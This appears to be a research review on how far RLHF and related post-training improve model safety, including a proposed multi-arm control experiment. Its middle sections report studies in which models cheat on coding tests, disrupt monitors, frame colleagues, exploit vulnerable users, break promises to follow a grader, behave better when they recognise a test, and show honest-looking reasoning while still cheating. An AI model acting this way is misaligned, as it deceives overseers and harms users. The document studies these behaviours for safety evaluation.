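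The largest decline, on bias, and the only improvement, on ethics, may have the same cause. In the bias test, the researchers gave the model a stereotype and asked whether it agreed, so "yes" was the biased answer. In the ethics test, they described an action and asked whether it was against human morality. All 983 actions were wrong, so "yes" was always the right answer. A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would therefore score worse on bias and better on ethics. Li and colleagues suspect that training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they use this to explain only the bias result. They regard the ethics result as a real gain, since ethics is closest to what the comparisons were meant to teach. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test, for which the right answer is "no", would show which explanation is correct.

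The privacy result is also open to doubt. The user tells the model a private detail and stresses that it is confidential, and the model is then asked to reveal it in the same conversation. Repeating the detail to the person who supplied it is a much smaller failure than giving it to a stranger.

Li and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly. Anthropic's 2022 study gives some reason to doubt this for truthfulness. It found that RLHF raised TruthfulQA scores for large models and that the gain grew with size. The two studies used different versions of the test and different starting points, so they don't contradict each other, but results from a 7B model are weak evidence about much larger ones.

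### Associations with dialect and race

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, looked for a bias that a labeller comparing two answers could hardly see. They gave Llama 3 8B tweets in African American English and the same messages in Standard American English, followed by an unfinished sentence about the writer, such as "He is". For each personality trait t, they computed

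q(t) = average of log( p(t | African American English) / p(t | Standard American English) )

A positive score means the model gives the trait a higher probability after African American English. A model with no such bias would score near zero on every trait. The base model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English.

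Training on Anthropic's comparisons left this pattern largely intact. Barnhart and colleagues tried DPO, a related method called ORPO, and RLOO. Of the three, only RLOO trains against a separate reward model and so counts as RLHF in the strict sense. DPO raised the average score by 0.175, which means that the probability of a typical trait after African American English, relative to Standard American English, rose by about 19%. When SFT came first, DPO raised the score by only 0.053, and they conclude that SFT makes biases harder to change. But the average combines good and bad traits, so it is a better measure of how much the associations moved than of prejudice. SFT may also have moved the associations itself before DPO began.

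Meta's finished assistant, Llama 3 Instruct, came closest to a flat pattern, which suggests that far more post-training can have some effect. Nearly all of its traits had become more associated with Standard American English, which the researchers consider a new bias. It is hard to say whom the shift disadvantages, since it applies to both favourable and unfavourable traits. The results are clearer when the prompt names a racial group. In every model, the five traits most associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average.

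The training may have been too weak to show what RLHF can do. The researchers updated small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights, and two reward models disagreed about whether the answers had improved for some of the trained models. In an earlier abstract of *Aligning to What?*, they wrote that RLHF mostly worsened the biases or left them about the same. The full paper's description, "only marginal changes", fits the data better. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) makes the stronger claim that alignment increases implicit bias by reducing a model's awareness of race.

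### When a more capable model looks safer

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable. A model that knows more will pick more true answers on TruthfulQA even if it is no more honest, and a model that reads questions more carefully will make fewer mistakes on an ethics test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the safety benchmarks it examined mainly track capability, while a few are only weakly related to capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability gains as progress in safety.

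An evaluator can check a benchmark for this problem by giving many models both the safety test and a range of general tests, then comparing the two rankings. If the rankings are nearly the same, the safety test adds little information. The same comparison helps to judge a training stage. Suppose that among models without RLHF, each additional point of general capability is associated with 0.8 more points on a safety test. If RLHF then raises capability by 5 points and the safety score by 6, the capability gain alone would predict 4 of those 6 points, and only the other 2 would be evidence of a further improvement in safety.

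The subtraction assumes that capability gained through RLHF has the same effect as capability gained in other ways. The 4 points still have value, because a model that knows which medicines interact is safer to consult than one that doesn't. But they aren't evidence that the model is more inclined to avoid harm.

A loss of general skill can also look like a loss of truthfulness. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage lowered reading comprehension unless the researchers mixed in pretraining text, and Li and colleagues' models may have lost some of their ability to answer multiple-choice questions. If so, their lower TruthfulQA scores would partly reflect that loss. A general multiple-choice test at each of the same stages would help to separate lost skill from lost truthfulness.

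### Safe in conversation, unsafe at work

Most RLHF prompts are conversations, but developers increasingly use models as agents that write and run code over many steps. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training carries over from conversations to this kind of work. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or by further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in Anthropic's coding environments, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

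Ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved in agentic ones. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training was among the remedies that worked, so the failure seems to come from narrow coverage rather than an inherent limit of human feedback. Another remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it has less reason to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

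Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a version with open models and reported it in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and programming problems with three built-in loopholes. One loophole let a program exit with a success code before the tests had run.

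The control models went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In the other version, the researchers trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the cheats and did not mention the cheats in the prompt. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, and the table shows how often they misbehaved afterwards in four other tests.

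| Model | General questions from earlier research | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Misconduct rates depend far more on the test than on the model. Asking the models questions revealed little misconduct, while the colleague scenario revealed it in up to two-thirds of cases. The 32B model misbehaved significantly more than its control. The increase is less certain for the 7B model because its control had also drifted towards misconduct. Training on the documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B behave worse even before any reinforcement learning, an effect that did not occur at Anthropic.

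The results from Golechha and colleagues only partly support the link between cheating and wider misconduct, and they don't test Anthropic's result about RLHF. The researchers gave the Olmo models a short round of SFT and no preference training. The GPT-OSS models had been through OpenAI's full post-training, and neither learned to cheat from the documents alone. Their earlier training may have protected them, but they differ from Olmo in so many other ways that we can't tell.

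When the Olmo models were trained with a KL penalty, which RLHF also uses, they still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The researchers saw this in a small number of runs and don't claim that the penalty caused it. If it did, the penalty could make a model's misconduct harder to spot.

### When users reward the wrong advice

Later training can also put pressure on a model's safety training, for example if a developer keeps training the model on its users' ratings. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, simulated this with 11 instruction-tuned models of 0.5B to 14B parameters. An AI judge played the users and scored how satisfied they would be. Half of the users preferred good advice, while the other half, whom the researchers call gameable, wanted encouragement for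 something harmful or agreement with their politics. The models could tell from the prompt which group a user belonged to.

The researchers measured how much more a model indulged the gameable users than the others, and took the largest gap during training. They did this in three environments, where the model was a therapy chatbot, a general assistant giving advice about harmful habits, or a chatbot discussing politics. The table shows the rank correlation between this gap and each of three properties of the models. A positive number means that models with more of the property tended to exploit gameable users more.

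| Property of the model | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Resistance to sycophancy on a standard test | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |

Larger models were safer as therapists and more harmful in the other two roles. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice environment step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The link reversed only when the prompt also stated outright which users were vulnerable and those users no longer wrote in a different style from the others. Larger models seem better both at acting on an explicit warning and at noticing from someone's tone that they want approval.

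In the advice environment, the standard sycophancy test and capability predicted harm equally well, while most of the other safety benchmarks predicted little. For both correlations to be this strong, sycophancy and capability must have a correlation of at least 0.57 across these 11 models, so the more capable models were also considerably more sycophantic. The sycophancy test may therefore have predicted harm only because it tracked capability, which is the problem that *Safetywashing* describes.

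The study also has one of the better examples of good behaviour carrying over. The researchers trained two 7B base models, from the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families, in the therapy environment in the same way as the chat versions. The base models learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. The chat models' earlier post-training had protected them against a reward that their developers had not planned for, probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses a model already writes, and these chat models seldom wrote harmful advice. They could also earn a high reward in safer ways, such as asking the user questions.

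Llama 2's chat version had both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show which stage provided the protection. The comparison also covers only the therapy environment, where larger models did well, and nobody knows whether post-training would have helped as much in the other two environments. Testing the models beforehand wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the 4B, 7B and 14B Qwen models all began with no gap, yet the 4B model ended up exploiting gameable users more than the two smallest models did.

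### Doing what the grader wants

A model disposed to help and a model disposed to seek a high score will act the same whenever the grader rewards helping. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that those beliefs guide its behaviour. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

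The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader prefers code with single quotation marks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other read the reverse. The documents described only what each side wanted, never how an AI had acted, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used a given style f:

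gap = logit R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − logit R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

R is the share of solutions written in style f, and logit p is the log odds, log( p/(1 − p) ). A positive gap means that the model follows its grader's preference. The two authorities need to disagree, because in early trials, where the documents described only one authority, models behaved as if everyone else wanted the same thing.

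Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Pairs that did not include the grader served as a control. Their gaps changed comparatively little, which shows that later checkpoints were not just more responsive to any documents about authority.

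The same method works for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finished tasks and leadership wants honesty, but only 9% of the time after reading the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so its gap came mostly from the change in its behaviour when it read that the grader rewards honesty.

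Two checks support the method. In the first, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. The method mostly identified whom each was trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. In the second, they tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

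All of this comes from reinforcement learning with automatic grading, mostly of code, so it isn't evidence that RLHF makes a model seek reward. Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking depends on the setting, and that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware in conversations of what earns reward, but they didn't test this. Applying their method to a model before and after RLHF, with documents in which human raters and users want different things, would test whether RLHF makes the model seek reward.

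The finding may not hold for other models either, since the o3 result comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and did not find the effect. Olmo may have learned less reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues warn that the documents and training needed a lot of adjustment before the method worked, so a null result on a new model could also mean that the training did not instil the beliefs.

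### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) approaches the same question mathematically. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The starting point is similar to the covariance formula for sycophancy, but the aim is to find which features of training make a trait spread.

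An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at first. As a simplified example, suppose training lasts 100 steps, and each step that rewards a habit multiplies that habit's odds by 1.1. With only one kind of task, a trick for that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards are both rewarded on every step. Both habits' odds grow about 14,000-fold, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. With ten kinds of task, each trick is rewarded on only ten steps and its odds grow 2.6-fold, while the general habit's odds still grow 14,000-fold. The general habit can then overtake a trick that was a thousand times more common at the start.

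The argument doesn't assume automatic grading, so it could apply to RLHF, where one reward model scores answers to very different requests. But trying to understand what the user needs, like trying to satisfy the grader, is a general habit that earns reward across tasks. If the reward model usually prefers answers that meet the need, training strengthens both habits. The theory alone doesn't determine which will dominate, because that depends on how common each habit is at the start and how often the reward model's scores conflict with the user's interests. The argument also complicates the lesson from Anthropic's coding experiment, in which varied safety training was a remedy. Variety can spread good conduct to more situations and, by the same mechanism, favour a model that behaves well to satisfy its grader.

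### Models that recognise a test

A reward-seeking model has a particular reason to behave well in tests, but any model that can recognise a test may act differently in one. This evaluation awareness can distort a comparison between training stages. Suppose a model behaves well 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 70% of the time otherwise. If the SFT model recognises 10% of the test prompts, it scores 72.5%. If RLHF changes nothing except that the model now recognises half of them, the score rises ten points to 82.5%, even though the model behaves no better with users.

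Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's score. OpenAI gives the example of a model that identifies a safety test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obeying every instruction. OpenAI also found that by the end of capability-focused training, some models reasoned about tests and graders so elaborately that it was hard to tell whether they believed they were being tested.

Golechha and colleagues tried to measure the effect by adding short statements to the prompt of a 32B Olmo model that had learned to cheat. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically. In one test, the model behaved well whenever its reasoning mentioned being tested. The same statements slightly increased misconduct in a similar model that had not learned to cheat. The researchers are cautious about these results because the differences were small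 and they tested only two models.

A model's written reasoning won't always reveal whether it has noticed a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. They had also seen models get around direct tests of reward-seeking. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. This is partly why they introduced false beliefs through training documents rather than the prompt. They aren't sure the approach will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been altered and hide what it would otherwise have done.

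## The experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers have tried most of the controls this question needs, but in different studies. Ouyang and colleagues included an SFT arm but no placebo reward. Singhal and colleagues included a placebo reward but used only simulated judges. Wen and colleagues used human judges and an oracle reward, but their reward model had no access to the evidence. The studies also used different base models, data and tests, so their results can't be subtracted from one another. A single experiment that built every arm from the same base model would make that possible.

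### Eight arms from one base model

| Arm | How researchers would produce it |
|---|---|
| Prompted base | Put an instruction and worked examples before each request, with no training |
| SFT on demonstrations | Train the base model to imitate answers that people wrote |
| SFT on preferred responses | Train the demonstration model further, to imitate the response labellers preferred in each comparison |
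| Best-of-n | Draw n responses from the demonstration model and keep the one the real reward model scores highest |
| RL, real reward | Train the demonstration model by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the labellers' choices |
| RL, shuffled labels | Do the same, but toss a coin to decide which response in each pair the reward model learns to prefer |
| RL, length only | Do the same, but reward only closeness to a target length |
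| RL, oracle | Do the same, but reward only correct answers |

SFT on preferred responses, best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the real reward would all use the same human comparisons, so none would have the advantage in human data that InstructGPT had over its SFT model. The labellers and the reward model would need access to everything required to check an answer, or the experiment would repeat the fault that Chandna and colleagues found in the QuALITY study.

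The rewards also need a common scale. In the formula for ideal RLHF, only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. If the length reward varied less than the learned reward, the length arm would be trained more weakly and might look harmless or useless for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the rewards to the same standard deviation over the SFT model's responses. They should also set the length target to the average length that the real-reward arm reaches.

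A reward model trained on shuffled labels gives nearly the same score to every answer, so rescaling its scores magnifies whatever accidental pattern is left. One shuffle might slightly favour long answers and another short ones. Each training run therefore needs its own shuffle, so that these accidental patterns average out.

The oracle arm requires prompts with known answers, such as questions about a document or programming problems. A request for dangerous help has no true answer, so a direct test of safety training would need a second version of the experiment, with comparisons about harmful requests and no oracle arm.

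### Three outcomes

The first outcome is approval, judged by people who did not label the training data. They would compare each answer with a fixed reference answer, without knowing which arm produced it. Complete blinding is difficult because preference-trained models often have a recognisable style, so the judges should also guess the arm, and the researchers should report how often those guesses are correct.

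Researchers need to score correctness separately from approval, using the same answers that the judges saw. Researchers could then calculate how often judges accept wrong answers in each arm. Average accuracy and approval scores from different prompts would not show this.

Finally, researchers would test behaviour in settings that none of the rewards covered. These might include programming tasks with loopholes, long conversations in which a user keeps insisting on a mistake, and dangerous requests unlike any in the training data. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the researchers should also estimate how often the models in each arm recognise the tests.

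### What each comparison would show

Eight arms make 28 pairs. The ten in the table come closest to changing one ingredient at a time.

| Pair | What a difference would show | What a tie would show |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations and prompted base | Imitation changes more than a prompt can | A prompt is enough to bring out the behaviour |
| SFT on preferred responses and SFT on demonstrations | The extra human data matters even without reinforcement learning | Imitating the preferred responses adds nothing |
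| Real reward and SFT on preferred responses | Rejected responses, or practice on the model's own responses, matter | Imitation gets as much out of the comparisons |
| Real reward and best-of-n | Reinforcement learning does more, or less, than select existing answers | Reinforcement learning only saves the cost of sampling |
| Real reward and shuffled labels | The labellers' choices matter | Reinforcement learning would have had this effect whatever they chose |
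| Real reward and length only | The learned reward teaches more than length | Rewarding length is enough |
| Length only and shuffled labels | Rewarding length has an effect of its own | Any effect of the length reward comes from the training process |
| Shuffled labels and SFT on demonstrations | Reinforcement learning changes the model even with an uninformative reward | The placebo has no effect |
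| Real reward and oracle | Human choices and true answers push training in different directions | Human choices are a good substitute for true answers on these tasks |
| Oracle and SFT on demonstrations | The training setup can change correctness | The setup is too weak to test whether a reward improves correctness |

Most of the other 18 pairs change several ingredients at once. For example, the real-reward model and the prompted base model differ by the whole training pipeline. The table's comparison of reinforcement learning with SFT on preferred responses also changes two things, because reinforcement learning uses both rejected responses and newly generated ones, while SFT uses neither. A ninth arm, trained with DPO on the same comparisons, would separate these two changes, because DPO uses rejected responses but no newly generated ones.

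The same two arms may differ on one outcome and tie on another. Suppose the real-reward arm beats both placebos on approval but ties with them on correctness, while the oracle arm is correct more often. RLHF would then have made answers more appealing, and human judgement would be the likely reason it did not make them more accurate. If the real-reward arm also beat the placebos on correctness and in the unrewarded settings, that would be good evidence that the model had learned something general from the labellers' choices. If its advantage appeared only on the training tasks, that would suggest the model had learned little beyond what labellers reward.

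### Why the training run is the unit of replication

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models. The random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, affects the order of the examples and which responses the model samples. Testing one model on 10,000 prompts measures that model precisely, but it can't show what another run with the same data and settings would produce.

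If two arms have k runs each, and each run faces m test prompts drawn at random, then

variance of the difference = 2 · ( s²/k + v/(k · m) )

where s is the standard deviation between runs and v is the variance between prompts. More prompts shrink only the second term. With one run per arm and s equal to 2 points, even an unlimited number of prompts leaves a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. The margins in the earlier invented example covered only the variation between prompts.

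*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a single training run can mislead. The researchers trained models with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three runs for each reward. They measured how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Every run gave a statistically significant result against its own controls, but the three accuracy runs gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher with only one of them could have confidently reported the wrong sign. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards.

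*What Broke & Why* accepts single runs for some measurements, such as a speed-up whose variation researchers can estimate within the run, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning.

### How many runs

Suppose runs of the same arm have a standard deviation of 2 points, including noise from the test, and researchers want to detect a difference of 3 points between two arms. They want an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual formula for the number of runs per arm is

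k = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/δ² = 2 · 7.84 · 4/9 ≈ 7

where δ is the difference to detect, 1.96 is the cut-off for the 5% test, and 0.84 provides the 80% power. Seven runs in each of eight arms makes 56. If each run takes three days on eight A100 GPUs, a type of processor common in AI research, the total is 56 × 8 × 72, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. This is slightly generous, since the prompted base model needs no training and best-of-n no reinforcement learning. Researchers could replicate the prompted arm by having seven people each write a prompt.

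The budget is based on small models and short runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used 24 A100s for each reinforcement learning run of an 8B model. Using that many GPUs would triple the total if the runs also took three days.

The assumed spread matters more, because the number of runs grows with its square. Published figures vary widely:

- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), coding scores had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points across three runs of a 32B model, and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7B model.
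- *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 1.0 point for a 35B model, but all three runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the figure leaves out variation from SFT.
- Near-identical runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* differed by about 1.6 to 2.0 points on average scores. The researchers attribute most of the variation on individual benchmarks to test noise.
- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35B model covered a range of 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried.

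A range of 7.7 points across three runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4.5, so detecting a 3-point effect would take about 36 runs per arm. However, the share of reasoning written in Greek, the target language, was the same in all three runs. The spread depends on what is measured, and these figures mostly concern accuracy. Researchers should therefore run a small pilot that measures approval and behaviour in unrewarded settings before committing to 56 runs.

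The spread across runs may also differ between arms. *PRIOR* (2026) compared reinforcement learning from two SFT starting points and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. With three runs each, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a placebo reward and a real one produce equally stable training.

Testing all 28 pairs of arms on three outcomes would produce about four false positives if every arm were equally good, so researchers should choose their main comparisons in advance. With seven main comparisons and a standard correction for multiple tests, they would need 12 runs per arm rather than seven.

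Showing a tie is also hard, because a non-significant difference may just mean that the experiment was too small. Suppose researchers declare a tie only if the 95% confidence interval lies entirely within 3 points of zero. With seven runs per arm, the interval extends 2.1 points on either side of the estimate, so the measured difference must be below 0.9 points. Two truly equal arms would pass this test only about 60% of the time, or about 80% with ten runs per arm.

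Even many runs on the same data would show only how those comparisons affect that base model. Another group of labellers might reward different behaviour, and the same training might affect another model differently. *Checking the Checkers* notes, for instance, that random rewards helped one Qwen model but did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo 2. Repeating the experiment on a second model family would double its cost but make a general conclusion much safer.

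### Why exact matching fails

Researchers can train two models on the same text in SFT, but in online reinforcement learning each model generates its own training text. Liu and colleagues explain that optimising a model changes the distribution of its responses. Two models trained with different rewards may start with similar responses, but they soon learn from different ones. A difference between the final models could therefore come from the reward scores, the new text, or both.

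A partial remedy is to train one model with the real reward, store every response it generates during training, and then train a second copy of the starting model on the same responses with a placebo reward. If the second model improved as much, the real scores would not be the cause of the improvement. Mao and colleagues used a similar design in their arithmetic experiment, but they varied the model and kept the reward fixed.

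This only partly solves the problem. The placebo model learns from text it did not write, and that text becomes less like its own as the two models diverge. The later responses also reflect the real reward, so the reward still has some influence on the placebo model. The stored-response arm should therefore supplement the ordinary placebo arms, where each model trains on its own responses.

Researchers also have to decide when to stop each run. A length reward is easy to satisfy, so 500 steps on it may change a model much less, or much more, than 500 steps on a learned reward. Saving checkpoints throughout would let them compare arms after the same number of steps and at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. A conclusion that held in only one comparison would be weaker.

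### Finding an untreated starting point

As in the Gemini comparison, reinforcement learning may already have influenced the SFT arm through its data. According to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek V3.2 used six specialist models trained by reinforcement learning to produce SFT data for a general model. The control needs demonstrations written by people without AI help, which are slow and expensive to collect.

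The base model can also have been trained on assistant data, as Olmo 3's was during midtraining. But according to *Olmo 3*, its developers also released the intermediate checkpoints, so researchers could start from the end of ordinary pretraining. That model would be weaker, and its web text might still contain chatbot answers, but it would not have seen the assistant data that the developers added deliberately.

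Leading companies rarely release the base models behind their strongest commercial assistants, and some open releases omit them too. *Olmo 3* notes that Alibaba published the finished Qwen3 32B model but not its base version. Outsiders can therefore test the finished model but can't train the control arms from the same starting point.

### What open pipelines allow

The Olmo 3 developers published the data, training code and checkpoints for every stage. Olmo 3 is a better starting point than Tülu 3 8B because the pretraining data of Tülu's base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, is not public. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists freely available SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for Tülu 3 8B and several Olmo models, as well as base checkpoints for the Olmo models. The reinforcement learning prompts that the Olmo team prepared would suit the oracle arm, because they have checkable answers and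 the team removed overlaps with the pretraining and midtraining data.

Neither pipeline includes RLHF in the narrow sense, so researchers can't use the published checkpoints to measure the effect of a reward model trained on human comparisons. They would have to collect suitable comparisons and train the RLHF arm themselves.

Checkpoints from an actual RLHF stage are available for a few other models. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compared base, SFT and later checkpoints from seven model families. Four of the later checkpoints came from DPO, one came from reinforcement learning for mathematics, and only those of InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade came from RLHF. Researchers can compare these two models before and after RLHF, but each has only one release per stage, so the comparison covers one training run per model, however many prompts they use.

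Computing cost need not prevent the small experiment. To choose a learning rate for SFT on its 32B reasoning model, the Olmo team ran four candidates on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. All 56 runs of the small experiment would take about 32,000, which would cost about $65,000 at the $2 per hour that *Olmo 3* assumes for the newer H100 processor. The human demonstrations, comparisons and final judgements would cost extra and could easily become the larger expense.

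Results from a 7B model might not hold for a frontier model, which may be better at both answering correctly and persuading a judge. Only the companies that own frontier models can run all the arms at that scale or let someone else do so.

### Whether the outside assessors could run it

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access. This is the most promising arrangement for a control study, because Anthropic has the base models, human comparisons and intermediate checkpoints that outsiders lack. But the study would also need a budget for dozens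 of training runs, which employee-like access to information doesn't necessarily include.

The results could also be difficult to publish. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster, and a comparison of training recipes might well raise the same concern. METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something important, so readers would know that evidence was missing, but other researchers could not check the result.

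OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI promises Apollo selected training checkpoints, relevant training data, and the tools and compute for independent tests. METR can sample relevant checkpoints and examine responses from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If the checkpoints include one from just before RLHF and one from just after, either group could measure how behaviour changed across that stage. The stored responses could also be used for the matched-text control if OpenAI allowed someone to train a second model on them. The quoted terms do not mention training control arms.

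Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is less able to do such work. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, existing evaluations and transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce could help choose which outcomes to measure by checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests measure more than approval, but it could not establish what RLHF caused.

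Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot on a more relevant question, whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls. The plan was for six evaluators to spend four months on this and three related questions. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had limited the pilot to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation and said discussions were continuing. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could at best compare behaviour before and after that part of training, and the comparison would bear on RLHF only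 if that part includes it.

A company could train the eight arms on a small model, using its own demonstrations and preference comparisons. Outside assessors would choose the main comparisons between arms in advance, hold the test prompts, and score the answers without knowing which arm had produced them. The company could keep its data and recipe confidential and still publish the differences between arms, the number of runs, and how much results varied between runs.

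## How much trust RLHF can bear without these studies

A company that could run the eight arms may reasonably doubt that it needs to. It has to decide whether a particular model is safe to release, and it can test that model directly. Knowing which training stage made the model safe wouldn't change the test results.

### Testing the finished model

This argument works well for release decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out from their tests that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. The three companies responded with tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. They didn't need to know how much of each model's caution came from RLHF, because the same precautions would have been sensible regardless.

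Developers also combine training with other safeguards, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, an approach called defence in depth. If a trained model answers 10% of dangerous requests and an independent filter misses 10% of those answers, users receive answers to 1% of the dangerous requests. A developer can measure that rate without working out what SFT and RLHF each contributed.

Where testing falls short, better tests often help more than a control study would. If a model passes 3,000 independent test prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of such prompts. At just under that rate, a service that answers ten million prompts a day would still fail almost 10,000 times a day. We would lower this limit by testing more prompts, not by learning what caused the good behaviour.

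The same is true of prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input designed to get around a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce that result, so in a test that allowed only one try, the model would appear to resist 93% of attacks. Giving testers more tries would correct this.

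### Dropping a stage that seems to work

Defenders of RLHF can also point out that no rival method has shown better results at scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls RLHF the "principal paradigm" for fine-tuning AI models. A developer whose model passes its tests takes a risk by removing a training stage, because the harm from losing a safety behaviour could far outweigh the computing time saved.

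A developer might still consider dropping RLHF to save money. Keeping it is a sensible default, but to find out whether it can be dropped, the developer has to train a model without it and test the result, which is a control comparison. Testing finished models can therefore settle this decision only if one of them was trained without RLHF.

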